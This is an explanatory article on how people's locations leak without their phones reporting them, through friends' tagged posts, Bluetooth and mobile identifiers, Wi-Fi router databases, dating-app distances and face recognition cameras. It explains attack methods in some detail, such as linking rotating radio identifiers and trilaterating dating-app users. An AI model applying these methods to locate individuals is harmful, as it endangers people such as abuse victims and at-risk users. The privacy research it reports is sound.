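# Learning where people are from proximity, faces, cars and homes, and what their locations reveal about them

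## What does it mean to learn a location indirectly?

Location privacy is a person's ability to decide who learns where they are and where they have been. The familiar threat is the smartphone, which works out its position from satellites, mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks and passes it to apps. Computer scientists also study threats in which the person's phone plays little or no part. Other people's posts and devices, cameras with face recognition, records about cars, and meters in the home can all show where someone was. Anyone who learns these places can then guess at things the person may never have told anyone, such as an illness or a political allegiance.

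Ruth, an invented example, lives alone and turns off location on her phone one morning. At 7.15 the smart meter in her flat, which sends electricity readings to her supplier, records the surge from an electric shower. From 7.50 it records only the fridge. At 8.10 a plate reader, a camera that records number plates automatically, photographs her car on the ring road. At 12.30 a friend posts a picture of their lunch, tagged with Ruth's name and the café's. At 2.40 a supermarket camera captures her face, and the shop's software matches it to a face from last month. Her phone has reported none of these locations, and no sensor has recorded that she was at a clinic at 2.00.

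Each of these records is a sighting, meaning it places a person, device or vehicle somewhere at a particular time. If Ruth's phone had sent its coordinates to a weather app, that would have been direct disclosure, in which the person's own device reports its position. Tuesday's sightings of her were all indirect disclosure, in which somebody else's sensor or data supplies the position. The sensor often measures something other than location. A smart meter measures electricity, but it sits at a known address, so the electricity used by a shower at 7.15 shows that somebody was there.

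Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin (2019), in *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy*, distinguish two ways one person's data can expose another. Some data features several people, as a group photograph does. Other data seems to concern one person but exposes a second through a correlation. For example, if a friend's phone reports that the friend is at a café, and any other evidence shows that Ruth is with the friend, then Ruth is at the café too. Car telematics, the data on position and driving that a car sends to its maker or another company, is harder to classify as direct or indirect, because it comes from Ruth's own vehicle but no setting on her phone affects it.

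### The five steps

An observer can get from scattered records to a private fact in up to five steps. A sensor at a known place records a sighting, and an identifier links sightings into a trace. The observer then uses the person's habits and geography to fill gaps in the trace, uses outside information to connect it to a name, and infers personal attributes from the places it includes.

*Quantifying Location Privacy* (Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, 2011) divides a map into regions and time into slots, and writes each sighting as a triple (u, r, t), meaning that user u was in region r at time t. Real sensors usually record an identifier rather than u. An identifier is anything that lets an observer recognise two sightings as the same subject, such as a number plate, a device's radio address, or a face template, which is the list of numbers a recognition system computes from a face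 to compare it with others.

Sightings that share an identifier form a trace, which *A Survey on Privacy in Human Mobility* (Monreale and Pellungrini, 2023) defines as a list of place-and-time pairs in chronological order. Some identifiers are more reliable than others. If the supermarket's software confuses Ruth with a stranger, it adds the stranger's shopping trips to her trace, and every later step uses the incorrect trace.

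Traces from fixed sensors have gaps. To fill them, Shokri and colleagues give the adversary (whoever is trying to learn what the person has not disclosed to them) a mobility profile for each target. The profile is a table of probabilities, such as the probability that Ruth will be in region j in the next time slot if she is in region i now. Physically impossible moves, such as crossing the whole city in one slot, get a probability of zero. A known home address can be added to the profile as a series of invented sightings there between evening and morning. When the past records used to build the profile also have gaps, the method repeatedly guesses the missing places from the current profile and re-estimates the profile from the completed trace. It then averages the profiles from many rounds.

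An analyst can fill the gap in Ruth's record at two o'clock by combining her habits with her other records. The meter rules out her flat. Suppose her past Tuesdays leave three candidates: the office at 50%, the supermarket at 30% and the clinic at 20%. The supermarket camera recorded her at 2.40. Suppose the chance of that is 50% if she was at the clinic at two, 20% if she was already shopping and 8% if she was at the office. Multiplying each starting probability by its matching chance gives 0.10 for the clinic, 0.06 for the supermarket and 0.04 for the office. Dividing by their total of 0.20 turns these into 50%, 30% and 20%. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, and it makes the clinic the most likely place even though there is no sensor there.

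Tying the trace to a name is called re-identification. An adversary who knows a few of Ruth's movements from another source looks for the trace that contains them, and a handful of points is often enough to single it out. The next step is attribute inference, which means working out a characteristic that the data do not state. It relies on points of interest, which are mapped places with a known function, such as a clinic or a mosque.

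The steps need not run in this order, and some disclosures skip several. The friend's post, for example, included Ruth's name from the start. Attribute inference can also succeed without a name on any record. Monreale and Pellungrini give the case of 100 records that match what an adversary knows about someone and all list the same disease. The adversary learns the target's disease without knowing which record is the target's.

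The four sources of indirect disclosure contribute unequally to the first four steps.

| Source | Sighting | Identifier | Help with gaps | Route to a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby people and devices | Tagged post, Bluetooth contact, shared internet address | Tagged name or radio address | Companions' movements before and after | Often immediate, through the tag |
| Faces | Camera at a fixed spot | Face template | Little, away from cameras | A named photograph or a watchlist (a set of wanted faces) |
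| Cars | Plate reader or telematics | Number plate or customer account | Telematics leaves few gaps, plate readers many | Vehicle register or account |
| Homes | Meter or device readings | Address or customer account | Rules the home in or out | The account holder |

Data from a home covers only one place, so by itself it is a poor trace of a person's movements. It is useful for learning occupancy, meaning whether anyone is in the building. Inferring personal attributes from any of the four sources usually also requires a map showing what each place is used for.

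### Who the adversaries are

*The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (Primault, Boutet and colleagues, 2018) uses "adversary" for anyone who can get access to mobility data. It usually models a company as "honest-but-curious", meaning that the company delivers the service it promised but also exploits whatever data it receives. It also assumes the company has maps, public transport timetables, databases of what each place is for, and records of the past movements of the people concerned. A company's access is continuous and covers many people at once, but only where its own sensors and customers are.

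Data brokers fill in the rest by buying location data. Serrano's *Privacy Risks in the Collection, Brokerage, and Use of Geospatial Location Data* describes the supply chain. Apps contain software kits from advertising firms, which send users' positions to aggregators. The aggregators pool and label the data, then sell it to brokers. Most of this data was first disclosed directly, but it matters for indirect disclosure because habits learned from last year's phone data can be used to infer where someone was during gaps in this year's.

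Police can search cameras, compel companies to hand over records, or buy data like any other customer. In the United States, the rules depend on the method. The Supreme Court required a warrant for mobile-mast records in 2018, and in June 2026 it recognised a reasonable expectation of privacy in location data, according to MediaPost's *People Have 'Reasonable Expectation' Of Location Data Privacy, SCOTUS Says* (2026). Agencies have been able to avoid the warrant requirement by buying data instead. The FBI told the Senate that it still buys location data from third parties, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how much data federal agencies buy, and Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, calls on Congress to make them disclose it.

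A partner or former partner usually has no access to a database, but already knows what other adversaries must work to learn: the home address, the car, the friends and the weekly routine. An abusive partner with a police login has both that knowledge and access to a database. Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026) reports the arrest of an officer who had allegedly used plate readers more than 2,000 times to track his ex-girlfriend. ABC News' *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026) reports a similar allegation against a North Carolina officer, involving cameras supplied by the company Flock. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (Ingraham, 2026), written for the Institute for Justice, an advocacy law firm, counts dozens of reported instances in recent years.

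Criminals may break into systems that reveal people's locations, or hire someone who can. The most serious example comes from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2025). In 2018, a person connected to the "El Chapo" drug cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched who went in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City, picked out an FBI official, and used the official's mobile number to obtain call records and the phone's location. According to the FBI, he also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The case agent said the cartel used the information to intimidate and sometimes kill potential sources or witnesses. The account involves both direct and indirect disclosure, and part of it relies on the word of a cartel contact, but it shows how tracking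 one person on camera can lead to harm to the people that person meets.

Adversaries also differ in what they want to learn, and Shokri and colleagues name three kinds of attack accordingly. In a localisation attack, the adversary wants to know where someone was at one moment, which may be all a jealous ex needs. In a tracking attack, the adversary wants the whole sequence of places. In a meeting disclosure attack, the adversary wants to know who met whom, as the cartel did.

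### Measuring location privacy

To compare these threats, researchers need a number. The usual choice is the adversary's expected error: how far from the truth the adversary's beliefs lie, on average. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2017) calls average error the "de-facto standard" since the work of Shokri and colleagues. Take every place x where the person might be, multiply the probability p(x) that the adversary gives it by its distance from the true place c, and add up:

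expected error = Σ p(x) · d(x, c)

A larger error means more privacy. At two o'clock Ruth is actually at the clinic, which is 1 km from the supermarket and 4 km from the office.

| What the adversary believes | Clinic (0 km) | Supermarket (1 km) | Office (4 km) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From habit alone | 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.3 km |
| After the 2.40 sighting | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.1 km |
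| Confident and wrong | 5% | 5% | 90% | 3.65 km |
| Surer of the clinic, same average | 40% | 3% | 57% | 2.3 km |

The first row works out as 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.3 km. One supermarket camera therefore reduced Ruth's location privacy by 1.2 km, about half of what she had. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015) notes that if distance is scored as 1 for every wrong place and 0 for the right one, instead of in kilometres, the measure becomes the probability of a wrong guess. In Ruth's case, that probability falls from 80% to 50%.

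How certain the adversary is does not show how accurate they are. The first two rows contain the same three percentages in a different order, so their entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is identical (about 1.5 bits), but the error in the second row is half that in the first. In the third row, the adversary is nearly certain and badly wrong. Shokri and colleagues point out that this can happen even to an adversary with unlimited computing power, if the person did something out of character that day. The adversary cannot detect the mistake, because computing the error requires the true location.

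The last row shows that this measure also has a weakness. The adversary's belief in the clinic has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the expected error hasn't changed because the adversary now considers the office more likely too. *Ensuring Privacy in Location-Based Services* (2020) found this pattern in a simulation, where a protection method kept the expected error close to its initial value while the adversary grew steadily surer that the user was at the one place the user wanted to hide. Someone with a single sensitive destination can therefore be poorly protected even when the expected error is high.

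### Why a person's own settings fall short

The location switch on Ruth's phone controls what her phone reports, but has no effect on the supermarket's camera, the road authority's plate reader or her friend's account. Humbert and colleagues cite a classic definition of privacy as the right to decide when, how and to what extent others receive information about oneself, and conclude that individuals often cannot exercise that right alone. They describe a man who ran his own e-mail server for 15 years, then found that Google held most of his messages because his correspondents used Gmail. People may not learn that a disclosure has happened. In one survey of 414 people that Humbert and colleagues cite, 52% had discovered only by chance that someone had shared photographs of them.

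*Quantifying Interdependent Privacy Risks with Location Data* (Olteanu, Huguenin and colleagues, 2016) measures how much location privacy people lose through reports of co-location, meaning that two people were in the same place at the same time. Co-location can narrow a search even when nobody names an exact place. If one person reports being in one district and a companion reports an overlapping district, both must be in the overlap. The study used GPS traces from Beijing to simulate an adversary who combined people's location reports with reports of who was with whom. A user who disclosed no location still lost up to 21% of their location privacy, measured as the adversary's expected error, because of what others reported.

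That figure shows the direction of the effect better than its size in daily life. Most of the tests involved five users on a grid of 25 squares, about 4.4 km across, and the researchers generated the co-location reports themselves because they could not obtain real ones. They say readers should take the results "with a pinch of salt".

Reporting false meetings did not help much in the same experiments. Users who did so never had more privacy than if they had reported no co-locations at all, because the simulated adversary knew how often people invent meetings and could discount them. Even changing identity can fail in real life. Hughes (2026), in *Woman Changed Her Identity To Escape Abusive Cop Ex-Boyfriend*, reports that the man still found her using Flock cameras. In the simulations, users cut the privacy loss by up to half when they coordinated what they disclosed, but that depends on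 a user's friends as much as on the user.

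## How do nearby people and devices reveal where someone is?

A tag that names both Ruth and the café directly reveals her location to an adversary. Most evidence from other people is weaker, because it shows who was with whom but not where. Olteanu and colleagues surveyed 132 users of Foursquare, an app for posting where you are, and found that 55% sometimes named their companions, although those users did so in only about 3% of their posts. Devices add evidence without anyone posting. Two phones that detect each other over Bluetooth are close together, and two that connect from the same internet address are probably using the same Wi-Fi.

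### Working out a place from company

Olteanu and colleagues start from two simple cases. In the first, described earlier, two companions report overlapping districts. In the second, two friends in different places post their exact locations at ten o'clock. At eleven, one of them posts that they have met, without saying where. They must be somewhere both could have reached within the hour.

Take a town of nine squares, three by three, where people move up, down or sideways and can cover at most two squares in an hour. At ten Ruth is in the top-left square and her friend Tom is in the bottom-right. Each could be in any of six squares by eleven, counting the one they started in. Only three squares are within reach of both. Suppose the adversary also knows their habits:

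| Square | Chance Ruth goes there | Chance Tom goes there | Chance both do | After Tom posts that they are together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 20% | 10% | 2% | 13% |
| Centre | 30% | 40% | 12% | 80% |
| Bottom left | 10% | 10% | 1% | 7% |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third, and the last column is each product divided by their total, 15%. Tom's post raises the chance that Ruth is in the centre from 30% to 80%, even though it mentions no place.

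This assumes that Tom is telling the truth. People also tag friends who aren't there, sometimes just to get their attention, so the model includes the probability that someone reports a meeting when it happened and when it didn't. Suppose Tom tags Ruth in half of their real meetings, and 5% of the time when they are apart. If Ruth is in the centre, the chance of a tag is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. Multiplying by her 30% chance of being there gives 0.069. Adding up the same product for every square she could be in gives 0.1175, so the probability that she is in the centre, given the tag, is 0.069 / 0.1175, or 59%. The tag still raises the adversary's estimate from 30% to 59%, but a reliable tag would help more.

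The full model repeats this over many hours and many people. It treats movement as a Markov chain, which means that a person's next region depends only on the present one:

- p_u(ρ, r) is the entry in user u's mobility profile for a move from region ρ to region r.
- g_uv(r, r′) is the probability of a report that u and v are together when u is really in r and v is really in r′.
- f_u(r, r′) is the probability that u, when really in r, reports r′, which allows for users who blur their location.

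From these and the reports, the adversary computes a posterior, meaning a probability for each region after taking all the evidence into account:

h_u,t(r) = Pr(u is in r at time t | all reported locations and meetings, background knowledge)

Later reports also count, just as the 2.40 supermarket sighting helped to place Ruth at two o'clock.

Posts by friends of friends can also help reveal where someone is. Suppose Una, who has never met Ruth, posts from the bottom-left square at eleven that Tom is with her. If both posts are true, Ruth is there too, although the chance of her being in that square was 7% before Una's post. If Una had instead met Tom at noon, her post would still have limited where he, and therefore Ruth, could have been at eleven. To make the best possible estimate, an adversary has to consider everyone connected to Ruth by a chain of meetings.

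Exact inference quickly becomes too much to compute as the number of people grows. With M regions and N people, there are M^N possible arrangements of the people in each time slot, and the exact method compares every arrangement with every arrangement in the next slot. On a map of 25 regions, two people have 625 arrangements, three have 15,625 and five have nearly ten million. The computation over T time slots grows as N² · T · M^(2N), so Olteanu and colleagues consider exact inference practical for only two or three people.

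This protects nobody, because approximations work well. One keeps only the one or two people who appear most often in reports with the target. Another, belief propagation, repeatedly updates the probabilities for each person's location from the probabilities of the locations linked to it, until they stop changing much. On the researchers' computer, exact inference for three people took about 43 minutes. Belief propagation for all five people in the test took under three seconds, and it located people more accurately because it used everyone's data.

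The Beijing traces came from GeoLife, a Microsoft Research Asia project that collected data from 182 people over more than three years. Using meetings with just one friend, the adversary reduced users' median location privacy by up to 62%. The 62% loss occurred when users hid a fifth of their locations, gave the rest exactly and reported every meeting. People who disclose that much already have little privacy, so a small change in distance is a large percentage. The largest median loss in distance was 260 metres.

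Two choices in the set-up probably raise these figures. The researchers kept only people who had shared a square with someone else in the group at least 200 times, and they let the adversary learn users' habits from the full traces, including the hours under test. The figures also depend on how the adversary is modelled. An earlier version of the study, *Quantifying the Effect of Co-Location Information on Location Privacy* by Olteanu, Huguenin and colleagues, used an adversary who took every reported meeting as true. It put the maximum loss at 75%, and at 16% rather than 21% for a user who disclosed no location.

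If Ruth and Tom are in the same place and agree on one blurred location to report, the adversary gets one clue to that place instead of the two it would get if they blurred their locations separately. This coordination at best halved the privacy loss, and it helped most when users always reported a location. It does nothing for people who report only their meetings, because they have no locations to coordinate.

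Inventing meetings can even help the adversary. If two friends never report real meetings and often invent false ones, an hour with no post suggests that they are together. Olteanu and colleagues also propose vaguer posts, such as "with a friend" instead of a name, which would force the adversary to consider many possible companions. They did not test how well that works.

Sometimes people want to hide who they are with. Camilli (2018), in *Preserving Co-Location Privacy in Geo-Social Networks*, gives the example of secret lovers, Alice and Bob, in a pub. One friend posts that she has just met Alice there, another posts the same about Bob, and the two posts carry the same address eight minutes apart. Neither friend mentions the couple, but anyone who sees both posts can infer that Alice and Bob were together. Camilli proposes that the network enlarge the published area until the two could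 plausibly have been apart. But if Bob's wife tries to post that she is with both of them and the network requires a larger area, she learns that somebody has asked it to hide something.

All of these defences need other people's cooperation, or at least software that acts on their behalf. *Interdependent and Multi-Subject Privacy*, a thesis that extends the co-location work, surveyed Facebook users and found gaps in their awareness of privacy risks on social networks.

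### Following a phone by its radio identifiers

Even when its owner posts nothing, a phone sends out separate identifiers to the mobile network, over Wi-Fi and over Bluetooth. If these never changed, anyone with receivers in two places could recognise the same phone at both, so manufacturers and networks periodically replace them with new temporary values. According to Rye and Levin (2024), in *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems*, in the mid-2010s phones began to randomise the address they use when searching for Wi-Fi, and in 2020 Android and iOS extended this to the address a phone uses on networks it joins.

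If Ruth's phone and a stranger's change their Bluetooth addresses while side by side, a listener can't tell which new address belongs to which phone. *CROSSLINK* (Dutta, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection breaks down when the listener monitors several radio systems at once, because each system changes its identifiers on its own schedule. In the paper's measurements, Bluetooth addresses lasted between 7 and 20 minutes. Mobile-network identifiers lasted about seven minutes on average for someone walking, since they change when the phone moves between certain base stations. Suppose Ruth's Bluetooth address changes at 10.07 but her mobile identifier stays the same until 10.10. The listener can use the mobile identifier to link her old Bluetooth address to the new one, then use the new Bluetooth address to link her old mobile identifier to its replacement.

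CrossLink, the researchers' program, does this in three stages using receivers that only listen. Each receiver records an identifier, a time and a rough distance to the phone. The first stage keeps every pair of sightings that could have come from one phone, which requires

distance between receivers ≤ (d + ε) + (d′ + ε′) + v · |t − t′|

Here d and d′ are the two measured distances, ε and ε′ are allowances for measurement error, v is the fastest speed the phone could be moving, and |t − t′| is the time between the sightings. In a crowd, many false pairs pass this test. The second stage removes them by comparing systems. For example, it drops a proposed link between an old and a new Bluetooth address if no mobile identifier could have accompanied both. It repeats such checks until they remove nothing more. The third stage builds a trace only from links that have no remaining competing links.

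Dutta and colleagues used a traffic model of Monaco to simulate 512 pedestrians over two hours in a dense area of 3.9 square kilometres, with receivers covering the whole area. CrossLink, which combines Bluetooth, mobile network and Wi-Fi signals, recovered the complete trace for 83% of the pedestrians. Bluetooth alone recovered it for 22%, the mobile network for 4% and Wi-Fi for none. Wi-Fi also added almost nothing to the combination, because the simulated phones were not connected to a network and used a new address for each transmission.

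The evidence from real phones is more limited. Twelve phones spent 40 minutes so close together that they could not be told apart by position. Combining systems raised the share of correct links from 62% to 71% for Bluetooth and from 25% to 75% for the mobile network. The researchers supplied the matching pairs of identifiers from before and after this period and left out Wi-Fi. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works, but the 83% comes from simulation, and the mobile part covers only 4G.

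The simulated result is also sensitive to distance errors. Walls and reflections sometimes make a phone seem much further away than it is. When the researchers added occasional large errors of this kind, the share of complete traces fell from 83% to 0.9%. It rose back to 61% when they widened the error allowances, which kept more true links but also left more false ones to remove.

CrossLink recovered less of each trace as the number of pedestrians in the area rose, because people spent more time near one another and their identifiers had more chances to mix. Faster movement also reduced tracking, since a fast phone could have reached more places between two sightings. Dutta and colleagues attribute the effect of speed to their simple formula, which allows journeys that nobody could really make. A better map of possible routes might remove some of the protection that speed gives.

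An adversary would need about $72,000 of receivers to cover the whole simulated area, which a police force or a company could afford. The adversary wouldn't need a company's help, whereas a geofence warrant orders a company to list the phones near a place. The researchers also simulated a protest attended by 113 people with phones. With receivers concentrated in one part of the area, an adversary could follow 75 of those people for at least an hour after the protest. The traces would carry no names, but an hour is often long enough for someone to get home.

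One countermeasure is to change all of a phone's identifiers at the same moment. Google and Apple did something similar in their Covid-19 contact-tracing system, where the Bluetooth address and the code it broadcast changed together. In the simulation, changing all identifiers together every 10 minutes still left 254 of the 512 people fully traceable. Changing them every three minutes cut that to 54. A phone is still easy to follow if no other phone nearby changes its identifiers at the same time.

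Dutta and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the chance that two phones side by side become impossible to tell apart. In one of their examples, where the phones spend ten minutes together, the limit is almost 100% for a system that rotates about once a minute, but only 7.5% for one that rotates about every ten minutes. A listener who monitors both systems fails only if the phones become indistinguishable on both, so the combined limit is also 7.5%. Making neighbouring phones rotate together would solve this, but strangers' devices would have to coordinate. The researchers reported the problem to Google and Apple and recommended synchronising the rotations within each phone, but had not received a reply when they published.

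### How a router's address becomes a position

Most Wi-Fi routers keep the same address for years and rarely move, which makes them good landmarks. A phone that knows its position from satellites periodically sends Apple or Google its coordinates and the addresses of the routers it can detect. The company stores an estimated position for each router. Another phone, or an app on it, can then work out the phone's location without satellites by looking up the routers around it. *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025), a study of Android app code that scans for wireless devices, explains that matching nearby router addresses against such databases is a highly effective way to locate the user.

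A neighbour's iPhone can add a router to Apple's database without the router's owner doing anything, even if the owner has never bought anything from Apple. Rye and Levin found that Apple's service would return the position of any router whose address someone submitted, without checking that the person was nearby. It also returned the positions of up to 400 nearby routers that the person hadn't asked about. Google's service returned only the estimated position of the device making the request, and charged for bulk use. The researchers located 491 million routers and other access points by guessing addresses and collecting the neighbours that Apple returned. Over a year, they located more than two billion.

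Router locations reveal little about people's movements unless an owner moves and takes the router along. Of 10 million router addresses that Rye and Levin checked daily for a month, only 0.06% moved more than a kilometre. Among small travel routers made by GL.iNet, which people take to hotels and on boats, 4.6% moved that far at some point during the year. Rye and Levin also followed what appeared to be soldiers' personal devices into the war in Ukraine. In their starkest example, someone leaves an abusive partner and takes the home router to a secret location. The partner may know the router's address and could then look up its new position, which in the researchers' experience appears after two to seven days of use.

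Selling a router can also reveal its owner's location. In *Buy it Now, Track Me Later*, Su, Levin and colleagues (2025) used image recognition to read router addresses from sellers' photographs on eBay. They then used a positioning database to find where the devices were before and after the sale.

Rye and Levin told the companies what they had found, and the responses varied:

- Apple began to exclude any network whose name ends in "_nomap", as Google had done since at least 2016.
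- SpaceX said it had started in early 2023 to randomise the addresses of its Starlink routers, region by region.
- GL.iNet said it had no plans to randomise the addresses of its travel routers.

The opt-out relies on router owners to act, and most of them have never heard of these databases. Rye and Levin would prefer every router to pick a new address each time it starts. They see no technical obstacle, because phones and laptops recognise a network by its name. Until then, they advise people who fear tracking to leave their old router behind when they move.

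### How distances in an app fix a point

Dating apps show people how far away other users are, and a few such distances can be enough to locate someone by trilateration. If Ruth is 3 km from a known point, she is somewhere on a circle around it. A distance from a second point gives another circle, which usually crosses the first in two places, and a distance from a third point shows which of the two is her location. An adversary can collect all three distances without travelling, because an app generally accepts whatever position a phone reports.

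Rounded distances can still reveal a precise one. If an app rounds to the nearest kilometre, the display changes from 2 km to 3 km when the true distance is 2.5 km, so anyone who finds the point where it changes knows they are 2.5 km from the other person. Hiding the number may not help either. If the app lets users filter by distance, it still reveals whether someone is inside or outside a chosen radius, and finding the edge of that radius also gives a precise distance.

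*Swipe Left for Identity Theft* (Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 popular dating apps in January 2023, using accounts the researchers had created. Six revealed a user's exact or nearly exact location: Badoo, Bumble, Grindr, happn, Hily and Hinge. TechRadar's *Privacy flaw in top dating apps could have revealed user location* puts the accuracy at two metres. Grindr was less precise because it rounded coordinates to squares of up to about 111 metres before they left the phone, but its users could be in more danger if someone found them. Grindr always hid distances in countries where it considered its LGBTQ users at high risk, such as Egypt, but the researchers could still recover the distances.

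Grindr began letting users hide their distance in August 2014, after a report of trilateration that year. *Your Neighbors Are My Spies* (Hoang, Asano and Yoshikawa, 2016) showed that an adversary could still locate users who hid it. One reason is that Grindr still sorted nearby users by distance, so a person's place in the list gave information about how far away they were. *Protecting K-Nearest Neighbor Queries from Location Inference Attacks* (2026) studies adversaries who see only the order of such a list and watch for changes in the target's rank. It counts an attack as successful if the estimate is within 100 metres of the target.

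An app can hide a user's exact location by making it coarser before calculating any distance. Tinder divides the map into one-mile squares and measures from the centre of the user's square, while LOVOO uses one-kilometre squares. Five other apps in the study measured from the centre of a town. An adversary can then find only the centre of the square or town, no matter how many readings they take. If the app also sorts its list by these coarser distances, the order no longer distinguishes between people in the same square.

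Dhondt and colleagues sent their findings, which also covered leaks of other personal data, to all 15 companies. Nine discussed the problems in detail and said they had deployed fixes. The researchers point to Tinder's popularity as evidence that a dating app doesn't need exact distances.

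## How do cameras with face recognition become a record of movements?

A phone can change its Bluetooth address every few minutes, but Ruth has the same face in every shop she enters. In *Head Count*, Marzani, van Ede and colleagues (2026) used faces to count crowds because phones now randomise their Wi-Fi addresses. Cameras also capture people who carry no phone.

### From a face to a sighting

When Ruth walks into the supermarket at 2.40, software searches each video frame for faces and draws a box around hers. It finds landmarks such as the corners of her eyes and mouth, then rotates and resizes the picture until they sit in standard positions. This step, called alignment, reduces the effect of a tilted head or a distant camera. A neural network converts the aligned picture into a face template, usually a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce more similar numbers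 for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people.

To compare two templates, a and b, the software computes a score. A common choice is cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when the two lists of numbers are in exactly the same proportions:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Two pictures of Ruth rarely score 1, because light, pose and camera angle all affect the template. The operator therefore chooses a threshold and treats any higher score as a match. The threshold was 0.64 at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, according to the British government's table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026). A score of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance that two faces belong to the same person, and the same threshold can be stricter in one product than in another. When a score passes the threshold, the system stores the match, the camera's position and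 the time as a sighting.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more people. Marzani and colleagues measured this trade-off with photographs of 130 people, using short codes computed from the templates. At one code length, the strictest setting recognised only 31% of people at a second simulated camera, with no false matches. The loosest recognised 98%, but 0.7% of its matches were wrong.

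### Watchlists, searches and indexes

How much a camera reveals depends mostly on what its operator keeps. With a live watchlist, the software compares each passer-by's face with a list of wanted people and deletes it if there is no match. *Facial recognition sting scans 34,000 faces in six hours* (Elworthy, 2026) reports that Cambridgeshire Police used this method in Peterborough on 16 May 2026, when two vans scanned more than 34,000 faces against a watchlist of 579 people. Police made seven positive identifications and arrested two men who had failed to appear in court. Two of the other people identified were registered sex offenders complying with their conditions, so a watchlist can also reveal where people are when they are doing nothing wrong.

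An investigator with a picture of Ruth can search stored footage for her face, including footage from days when nobody suspected her of anything. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, lists a report that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. Investigators can also compare an unknown face from a recording with named photographs to identify the person.

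Continuous indexing discloses the most because the system stores a template, place and time for every face it detects, whether or not anyone is looking for that person. If the Peterborough vans had done this, they would have stored about 34,000 sightings instead of seven. An index built over months could show where Ruth had been, who regularly arrived with her, and who else had visited both a clinic and a party office.

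The index also moves the slow computation to the time of recording. *TRACER* (Chunduri, Lu and Arulraj, 2025), a study of searching camera networks mainly for vehicles, calculates that 1,000 cameras recording 10 frames a second produce about 0.9 billion frames a day. The standard recognition software it uses processes about 10 frames a second on one server-grade graphics processor, so one processor would need more than two and a half years to search a single day of unindexed footage. With an index, the search only has to compare lists of numbers.

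Running face recognition on everyone who passed a few cameras was already cheap in 2019. The New York Times ran one day of footage from three public cameras at Bryant Park in Manhattan through Amazon's commercial face recognition service. The service detected 2,750 faces over nine hours, and the whole project cost about $60, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The figure counts detections rather than identified people, and someone who appeared in several frames could be counted more than once.

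### How many matches are wrong?

Suppose an adversary compares Ruth's photograph with N stored faces of other people, and the software wrongly matches a fraction f of such pairs. The expected number of false sightings is

expected false sightings = N · f

With a million stored faces and a false-match rate of one in a million, a search returns one false sighting on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. At one in 100,000, the average is ten and at least one is almost certain. Suppose the million faces sit alongside four real sightings of Ruth, and the software finds all four:

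| False-match rate | False sightings in one search | Share of results that are really Ruth | False links if the system compares all million faces with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 29% | 5 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 80% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99.8% | 5,000 |

The numbers in the last column are so large because a million faces make about 500 billion pairs. An operator who wants a trace for everyone therefore needs far more accurate software than one who is looking only for Ruth.

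Real errors are not independent, because a stranger who looks like Ruth may match her every time they pass a camera. One resemblance can therefore add a series of false sightings. Larger collections are also more likely to contain a close lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes research in which the scores of the best-matching strangers rose as the collection grew, while scores for the right person barely changed. In another study it cites, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by roughly the same amount each time the collection doubled, from 1,000 people up to 64,000.

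The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main accuracy tests, and had evaluated more than 400 algorithms by the time of *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). For one-to-many searches, it reports two rates. The false negative rate is the share of searches that fail to find someone who is in the collection. The false positive rate is the share of searches for someone who isn't in it that still return a match. In July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a false positive rate of 0.001 (one search in 1,000), according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). If the collection held a million faces, that would be about one false match per billion comparisons, far better than any row in the table.

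The best results have improved since then. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million identities. It also said its errors on visa and border photographs were more than 40% lower than those of its 2025 entry, though it gave no error rates.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Those rates may not hold for pictures taken on a street. A ceiling camera may capture Ruth from above, in poor light, while she looks at her phone. NIST also distinguished identification, which uses a threshold, from investigation, which can set the threshold to zero. With no threshold, the software returns a ranked list of candidates even when the right person isn't in the collection,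 and a human has to reject them all.

Norfolk Police cite tests of live police face recognition systems by Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The systems falsely matched fewer than one passer-by in 10,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and fewer than one in 100,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Both rates equal less than one error per 100 million comparisons between a passer-by and a person on the watchlist.

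Results from actual deployments have been better still:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, London, 2025 | Over 3 million | 12 | Over 250,000 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 1 | Over 470,000 |
| Greater Manchester, October 2025 to July 2026 | About 678,000 | 2 | About 339,000 |
| British Transport Police pilot, London stations | Over 330,000 | 1 | Over 330,000 |

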